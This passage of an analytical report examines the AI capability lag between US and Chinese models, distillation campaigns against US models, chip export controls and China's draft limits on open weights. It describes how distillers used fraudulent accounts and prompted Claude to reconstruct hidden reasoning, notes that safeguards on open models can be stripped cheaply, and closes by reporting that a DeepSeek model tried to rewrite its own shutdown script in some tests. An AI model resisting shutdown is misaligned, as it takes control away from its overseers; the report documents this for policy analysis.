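| Cloutier and colleagues, coding and office work | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

These results could all be right, since each tester included different kinds of work. Interconnects warns that averages can hide a very large gap on one test. It predicts that open-weight models will stay closest in coding, where training data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

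A test can also be too easy to reveal any lag. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven Chinese and American models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them got everything working, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), but the price ranged from $4.08 for one of Alibaba's models to $48.99 for Claude Fable 5.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, tracks open-weight models on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 64 days on the day it came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each one matches a leader's model that is two months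 old, the lag is two months on release day, rises to six just before the next release, and averages four. Raschka's method would give a lag of two months for this follower, while Epoch's daily average would give four.

Score gaps depend even more on the choice of index. On Raschka's fixed index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, so the follower was 8% lower. On the current Artificial Analysis index, which now includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, Tom's Hardware reports scores for the same two models that differ by 28%. Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the best score is rising.

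Nearly all of these lags run from one release date to another, so they leave out the time that developers hold finished models back. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. These delays are as long as many of the lags in this section, and outsiders rarely know how long a follower held its model back.

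### Whether the gap is closing

Several groups have measured the lag more than once, and their results point in different directions.

| Source | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, cyber | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (first half of 2026) |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |
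| Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months (reasoning models) | 4.8 or 6 months (agents) |
| Raschka, lag on release day | 130 days (DeepSeek R1) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Forum analysis of 17 benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | Growing since then |

The two Epoch figures don't show a change, because Epoch used a different method each time and the second result is well inside the first one's margin of error. The drop in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six also looks doubtful. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by only a point or two on most of the tests both took, and it was no better on PortBench. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 listed no tests of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been furthest behind Opus 4.6, so some of the drop may come from the change of tests.

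Cloutier and colleagues say the time needed to catch up has halved in each round. That holds if the latest round began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. If it began with GPT-5.2, which did better on their tests, catching up took six months, down less than a third from 8.5 months. Raschka's figures don't fall steadily either. Llama 3.1-405B lagged by 71 days in 2024, while Amazon's Ergo, a more recent model, lagged by 175 days.

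AISI and the forum analysis offer better evidence, but their results conflict. AISI measured only cyber skills and hasn't published its 2025 results in detail. It also warns that its latest figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The forum analysis covers more subjects and uses one method throughout, but some of its early scores come from the developers, and it has only a handful of measured gaps for any one period. Both could be right if followers narrowed the gap in cyber skills but fell further behind in other areas.

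The figures don't show a reliable trend. Since early 2025 the lag has stayed in single-digit months on almost every measure, despite faster progress at the frontier. Qian notes that Chinese models kept trailing in evaluations over the past year, even though people continued to describe China as catching up. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and American companies are making their models harder to distill. The only hint of this so far is the wider score gap in November.

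### A measurement that would settle it

To measure the gap convincingly, one organization would need to run the same private tests on every leading model, closed and open, for several years. Many of the tests would need to be long jobs, hard enough that the best model fails most of them at first, so that the gap doesn't disappear from view as it did with the coffee shop. Each model would get the same budget and the settings its developer recommends, and the tester would run the open-weight models on its own computers. CAISI already does much of this, but its set of tests changes from one report to the next.

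The tester would also need to record when each developer finished training its model and when it released it. That would require access to unreleased models from both American and Chinese companies. METR and a few other outside groups have some such access in the United States. Without equivalent access in China, the tester could precisely measure the lag between public models but not how far apart the two countries are.

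With such records, the tester could measure the time between a closed model first reaching a new level and an open-weight model matching it. Levels that no open-weight model has matched yet have to count as well, because leaving them out would make the followers look faster than they are. For example, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in April 2026. When Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, the lag at the 57% level was already about three months, and nobody could yet say how much longer it would get.

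## How much followers depend on the leader's models and chips

A follower can stay within a few months of the leader by copying its models or by doing good research of its own. The leader can slow a follower that copies by withholding access to its models, and such a follower will struggle to get ahead of the model it copies. A follower that makes its own discoveries has neither problem. Chinese developers do some copying and some original research, and many of them train on American chips, so the United States could try to cut them off from its models, its chips or both.

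### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to predict the answers word by word. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They had to pay for each o1 answer only once and could then reuse it freely.

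A student model usually learns more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answer, because the answer alone doesn't show the steps. American companies therefore hide much of their models' reasoning, and distillers try to recover it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and also had it grade answers, which could provide the scores for reinforcement learning.

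*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that models trained by imitation do much worse as tasks get longer. A likely reason is that the student model mostly sees what the teacher model does when things have gone well. After its first mistake, the student is in a situation the examples rarely cover, so it is more likely to make another.

Reinforcement learning deals with this by having the student practice on its own attempts, including the failed ones. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that the big jumps in ability now come from this practice. A model has to solve a task at least occasionally before practice can improve it, and distilled examples are an efficient but not essential way to get it that far. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient and produced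 a slightly odd model.

### How much it helps

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment on a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained it on mathematics problems with only the final answers, and separately on worked solutions from three commercial models. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

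| What the small model trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions helped the student enormously on the easy problems, but on the hard ones they added only one to five points over final answers alone. Even the easy result may overstate the benefit of distillation, since a starting score below 1% suggests that the student didn't know the expected answer format. Summaries of the teacher's reasoning also helped, though less than the full reasoning, so hiding it weakens distillation without stopping it.

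Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and larger students retain more of the teacher's performance. Epoch AI compares R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (weights) at a time, with Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On MATH, R1 scored 97%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same three models scored 72%, 62% and 34%. Distillation reduced the compute needed to reach a given score more than a hundredfold on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA.

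Ho's overall guess is also a severalfold saving, but the evidence for it is weak. One piece of that evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best other models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation alone.

Distillation can save a much larger share of compute for small models. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch at 1.2 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), and the compute for a distilled version at about 622. That is a nearly 2,000-fold reduction, but an 8-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier. A follower that wants to match the leader still has to train a very large model on ordinary text first, and distillation doesn't greatly reduce the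 compute needed for that.

### The accusations

OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation in early 2025, when DeepSeek became famous. A year later, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026).

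On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment details and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still going on, and saw the company switch nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

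In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about a bigger campaign, which it attributed to people connected with Alibaba. According to The Standard, the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total is more than the other three campaigns combined.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, yet its models have been among the most influential in China. It may have learned more from OpenAI's models or needed less help.

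The dispute over Kimi K3 began within a week of its release. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand.

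On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation of distillation so far, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations" and switched automatically to another route when one stopped working. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also repeated the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for Kimi K3.

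The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek don't fit. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 a month later, while OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list as written can't explain R1's original success.

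The evidence on Kimi K3 is mixed too. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the model calls itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that models pick up this habit when they train on Claude's outputs. Kimi K3 was therefore probably trained on some text from Claude, but the finding doesn't show which Claude model the text came from or how much it helped. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3.

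### The replies

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, its first direct response on Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The Korea Times reports that after the September advisory, Beijing accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training Kimi K3 on data distilled from American models.

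Chinese officials seem to have been somewhat more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told US officials that distillation is a standard technique but that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to Reuters. They made no specific commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection begins.

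Some outside experts also think the US government has overstated its case. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to the lack of public evidence and to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Shen writes for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

The ministry is right that American companies also train on other companies' outputs. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training, as Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports. The objections to the Chinese campaigns are mainly about their fake accounts, scale and breach of the companies' terms. Those things matter legally but don't affect how much a student model learns.

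The more important disagreement is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have obvious reasons to answer as they did. The experiments fit the second view better. A severalfold saving would greatly help a company short of chips, but it wouldn't produce a model like Kimi K3 without a lot of other work.

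### If the leader cut off its models

No one has yet seen what happens after a complete cut-off. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and Chinese programmers switched to open models, at first mostly Meta's, according to Tobin in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it still recorded millions of exchanges with Chinese developers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

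The American companies can make distillation harder by slowing down suspicious accounts, hiding more of their models' reasoning and sharing information about resellers. The US agencies also advise them to slightly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The law offers little help so far, as US export controls don't cover distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026).

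If the blockade on distillation worked, Chinese developers would probably slow down for a while. Beren thinks they could hire Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American developers already do through companies such as Scale and Surge. They distill because it is much cheaper and easier. Interconnected also expects a temporary setback, and expects it to hurt small independent developers most because they lack the data that companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi collect from their own products.

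Followers could also learn from other models. According to Lambert, the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and open-weight models, which nobody can cut off access to, are now good enough to replace Claude or GPT for many purposes. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays the view that China's other developers keep up by building on the models DeepSeek releases. If so, those developers may depend as much on DeepSeek as on anyone in the United States.

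A cut-off would hurt a follower most when the leader's models have just gained a new ability. Lambert's example is research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and a follower could use their solutions to start training its own. No open-weight model could provide solutions as good. The follower would have to start that training another way, which might add months to its lag in physics while hardly affecting its lag in older skills.

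A follower that distills a leader's model can sometimes surpass it. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and says it is no longer always true that distilled models fall short of the originals' full performance, as the White House has claimed. Distilled models can surpass the originals because reinforcement learning lets the student discover methods the teacher never showed it. Staying ahead in every area is harder. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

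### What Chinese developers have contributed

Chinese companies depended much more on American AI in 2023. That November, the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used some of the technology in Meta's LLaMA. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* said Chinese companies relied almost entirely on American systems, and more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers put China at least a year behind the United States.

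Since then, Chinese developers have produced methods that others use. Epoch AI singles out two from DeepSeek, which published both in the first half of 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read, so that it needs less memory for long documents. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt. If attempt i scores rᵢ, its advantage is

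Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in four is right and scores 1, and the rest score 0, the right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual method before GRPO needed a second large model to predict how well each attempt would do. GRPO instead compares the attempts with each other, which saves the memory and compute the second model used.

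The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) concludes that some Chinese advances in architecture and training are now industry standards. The commission advises Congress on the risks of trade with China, so it has little reason to flatter Chinese companies. American developers also learn directly from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. This was legal because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly.

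These methods mostly get more out of scarce chips, as one would expect from companies that don't have enough of them. The ideas that changed the direction of the field, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Ho sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to find new methods faster than companies with a lot, since testing ideas also takes compute. Chinese developers seem able to do much more than copy, but they haven't yet introduced a new approach that American developers had to follow.

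### Chip controls and their record

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and the government restricted those too, a year after the first restrictions. In December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

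Policy has been less steady since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule that also covered the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. In April 2025 the US government banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and in July it allowed them again under license. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. A memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and on 16 November the government announced further restrictions.

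Chinese companies have found ways around the rules. Epoch AI thinks smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips into China. Some companies use chips abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centers. If Kratsios is right about the servers in Thailand, Moonshot did something similar with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars Chinese companies from buying.

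Chinese chips can only partly replace Nvidia's. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so Huawei's target was equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. Several developers had to share that supply, which was only about twice what DeepSeek alone reportedly had by January 2025. Many of the Huawei chips were also defective, according to Epoch AI.

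The Insider reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it didn't have the computing power to serve them. An analyst in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says that to run well, the model needs racks of Nvidia's best chips, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. The controls may have done more to limit how many people a Chinese company can serve than how good its best model is. But the two are connected, because chips used to serve customers aren't available for research.

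Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more useful, because a follower needs advanced chips both to collect the data at scale and to train on it. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the controls, but the argument is reasonable. Anthropic also says that fast Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. But good Chinese research, smuggled chips, or both could explain it equally well.

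### How a large compute gap fits with a lag of months

In May 2026, Liang told investors that China had only 5% of US compute and was two years behind as a result, according to a transcript on GitHub cited by Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Cheung and Wang also report that the four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, about nine times as much as their Chinese counterparts, which spent under $40 billion. However, one year's spending doesn't measure the total number of chips a country has.

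A two-year lag is much longer than the seven months that Epoch AI measures between the two countries' models, but Liang may have meant a lag in compute. The compute used to train notable models has been growing about 4.1 times a year, and at that pace a twentyfold increase takes 2.1 years. So "two years" could well be how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has now, while Chinese models are much closer behind.

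A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much goes into any one model, because the United States divides its chips among several large developers and many millions of users. The compute gap between individual models is smaller than the gap between countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5, a model eight months older, in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it took about a seventh as much compute to train as GPT-5.

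Some of that sevenfold difference disappears simply because methods improve over eight months. With R, g and t again standing for the compute ratio, the yearly gain in efficiency and the lag in years,

R = gᵗ × d,

where d is whatever other help the follower has, including distillation. With R at 6.8 and t at two-thirds of a year, the answer depends on how fast efficiency improves.

| Efficiency gain per year | Saving after eight months | Left for distillation and other help |
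|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 times | 7.4 times | none |

If efficiency triples each year, DeepSeek needed about as much extra help as Ho attributes to distillation, but if it improves twentyfold each year, DeepSeek needed none. Researchers have published estimates across this whole range, so we can't tell from the compute gap whether Chinese developers depend on distillation. The higher estimates may also include some gains from distillation, because many of the models they are based on were trained partly on other models' outputs.

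The gap in compute may still grow. Ho expects American companies to have data centers with millions of chips soon, and thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to narrow the gap in models much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that gap may be widening.

### What would tell the explanations apart

One test of this dependence is how well followers do on skills the leader doesn't let outsiders copy. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why Kimi K3 did so much worse on the British and American cyber tests than on general ones. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that distillers could hardly have copied.

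The explanation is plausible, but GLM-5.2 doesn't fit it well. CAISI found that model closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, even though the US agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of distilling American models too. Kimi K3 may also have struggled simply because followers tend to do worse on long tasks of any kind. A better test would compare filtered and unfiltered tasks of the same length and difficulty. If followers were much further behind on the filtered ones, that would be strong evidence that they rely on copying.

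Company accounts provide more evidence on how much followers copy. A developer that copies the leader should need fewer failed experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute on the final training of its models. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending before going public. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training than OpenAI, but Z.ai didn't. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and a copier might also spend heavily on experiments to find out which of the leader's ideas work.

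Tightening one restriction at a time would be the most informative test. If American companies made their models much harder to distill while China's supply of chips stayed the same, a longer lag a few months later would suggest that copying had kept the lag short. If the lag grew only after the supply of chips fell, chips would be the better explanation. In late 2026 Chinese developers are losing rented chips just as American models become harder to distill, so a longer lag in 2027 wouldn't show which change had caused it.

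## Whether the strongest models will go on being published

A developer that can no longer distill Claude or GPT can still download Kimi K3 and build on it. That option depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their weights. Nothing obliges them to, and any of them could offer its next model only as an online service. Since October 2026, the Chinese government has been drafting rules that would give it a say in whether they publish.

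### Why companies give models away

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at about $200 million. A company that publishes one gives up much of the chance to charge for it, so it must expect to gain something else.

Part of the gain from publishing is reputation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one and earned the company respect. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 but changed course after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. Its bigger concern was trust. According to Cheung and Wang, one of its directors said that American customers wouldn't accept an online service run by a Chinese company. They will accept a model that they can run on their own servers. A study by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many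 models, found that Chinese open models accounted for 1.2% of global use in late 2024 and nearly 30% a year later.

Outside developers also build on what they download, and Alibaba's Qwen now has more than 200,000 derivatives. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, doesn't think this improves the original model much, but it brings in customers. For example, a start-up could train a legal assistant on top of Kimi K2 and serve lawyers Moonshot would never have reached. Alibaba benefits more directly, because many people who use Qwen rent Alibaba's computers to run it. A free model nearly as good as Claude or GPT also limits what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, which leaves them less to spend on their next models.

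Most of these reasons are strongest for a company that is behind. Yang said in March 2024, before Moonshot had published its Kimi models, that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to open it, and that laggards were the ones who might. If Yang was right, open release helps followers stay close to the frontier, but they have less reason to keep publishing their models as they catch up.

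Some analysts offer the simpler explanation that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many users, so they publish their models and let others run them. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this, arguing that Alibaba has more chips than any other Chinese AI developer yet publishes the most, and that Meta published Llama without a chip shortage. Their argument was good in August 2026 but is weaker now. Alibaba released its newest flagship without weights in the autumn, while Moonshot, which had to turn away new users after Kimi K3 came out, published that model in full. ByteDance, another large company, has always kept its Doubao models closed. Chinese media also reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted the revenue from paid access.

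### Why Beijing has allowed it

The Chinese government could have stopped these releases at any time. Cheung and Wang think it let them continue because publishing models helps with the shortage of computing power. Developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model once they have its weights. Publication also brings influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt China's models will come to accept its technical standards and rules.

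Cheung and Wang add that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline, on classified data, and no foreign provider can cut them off. This explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights, but not why foreigners should have them too, since a company could give them to the army privately.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that China loses little by publishing its models. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, has stronger models of its own. Both parts of that argument get weaker as chips become cheaper and Chinese models improve.

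In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Some observers took his encouragement as settling the question, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as a sign that Beijing wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed regulating AI models in tiers. At a roundtable held by the country's highest court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models should only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would need a security assessment and would fall under export controls, and developers would mostly keep technology central to national security unpublished. Huang Li, another scholar, would prohibit publishing any weights that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find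 flaws in software. By July the Ministry of Commerce was discussing limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

### The draft of 16 October

The result was Announcement 48, in which the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would require a license to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or is at a "global leading" level.

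According to ChinaTalk (2026), no Chinese model had met the compute test by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute used in Chinese training runs grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, as it has for notable models, the largest would meet the test in about 14 months, though a chip shortage could delay that.

Four Chinese models already have two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. A model can be this large and still fall far short of the compute test because of a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the network for each token. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

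C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use at a time and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but as its name indicates, it uses only 95 billion at a time. It would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used all its parameters for every token, 7 trillion would be enough.

A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a smaller model. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times the size. The "global leading" test could still apply to such a model, since it covers any model in the world's top ten on public rankings of overall performance, specialized skills, usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things. ChinaTalk points out that the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and that rankings often disagree.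 A mediocre model might qualify just because many people use it.

What a company would have to do depends on how the model leaves China:

| What happens to a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | No license needed |
| The company publishes new weights | Automatic license |
| The company runs it on its own servers abroad | Automatic license possible |
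| The company installs it on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary license |
| Someone exports weights that are already public | Exempt |

State media describe the automatic license as "immediate approval upon filing", so the draft wouldn't by itself stop Moonshot from publishing its next model. But the company would have to notify the government first, and the government could later turn the automatic license into an ordinary one without building a new system. The analyst Alex Colville says it is unclear what immediate approval will mean in practice (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

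The automatic license is only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists bans on models trained on China's "core data" and on AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defense or government systems. A lot may therefore depend on whether officials treat a general model that is good at writing attack code as banned technology.

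The exemption for public technology could also encourage companies to publish sooner, which the ministries presumably didn't want. ChinaTalk notes that a company with a large model nearly ready has a reason to publish it before the rules become final.

### What has happened since

The announcement immediately required companies to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement began on 16 October and lasts until the new list comes into force. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), says that licensing a model's weights to a foreign user counts as an export. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open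 release.

On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the system and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the revision as a proposal.

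Companies started changing their releases without waiting for the final rules. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed its security and warned organizations about flaws in their systems.

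Reducing a model's dangerous abilities should protect against misuse for longer than adding a filter. A filter checks requests and answers on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, says users can strip such safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If the developer leaves material on cyber attacks out of the training data, users have to teach the model those skills themselves. They can still do this, and a model that is good at finding bugs for honest programmers already has some of the skills. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that the method is a good compromise but that nothing can remove the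 risk completely.

In July, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* had listed two signs that Beijing was limiting open release: a closed flagship from a company that used to publish its best, and open models with government-required limits built in. Alibaba's decision and the weaker cyber skills look a lot like these signs. But Alibaba had kept an earlier flagship closed, apparently for business reasons, and nobody has shown that the government ordered the other changes.

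### DeepSeek's tiers

On 3 December DeepSeek published rules for deciding when to release weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company still intends to publish its models, but will now approve a model's online service and its open release separately. It will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

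DeepSeek follows its normal procedure for a model weaker than the best open one in an area. If a model matches or beats the best open one but not the best closed ones, the company has to reduce the risks, test the model without its filters, consider releasing it in stages and get approval from an ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed ones, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis shows that the risk is below the level it considers unacceptable, with a margin of safety. It hasn't promised to publish that analysis in full.

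People who download a model's weights get it without the provider's filters, which can make it behave differently. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and in 40% with them off.

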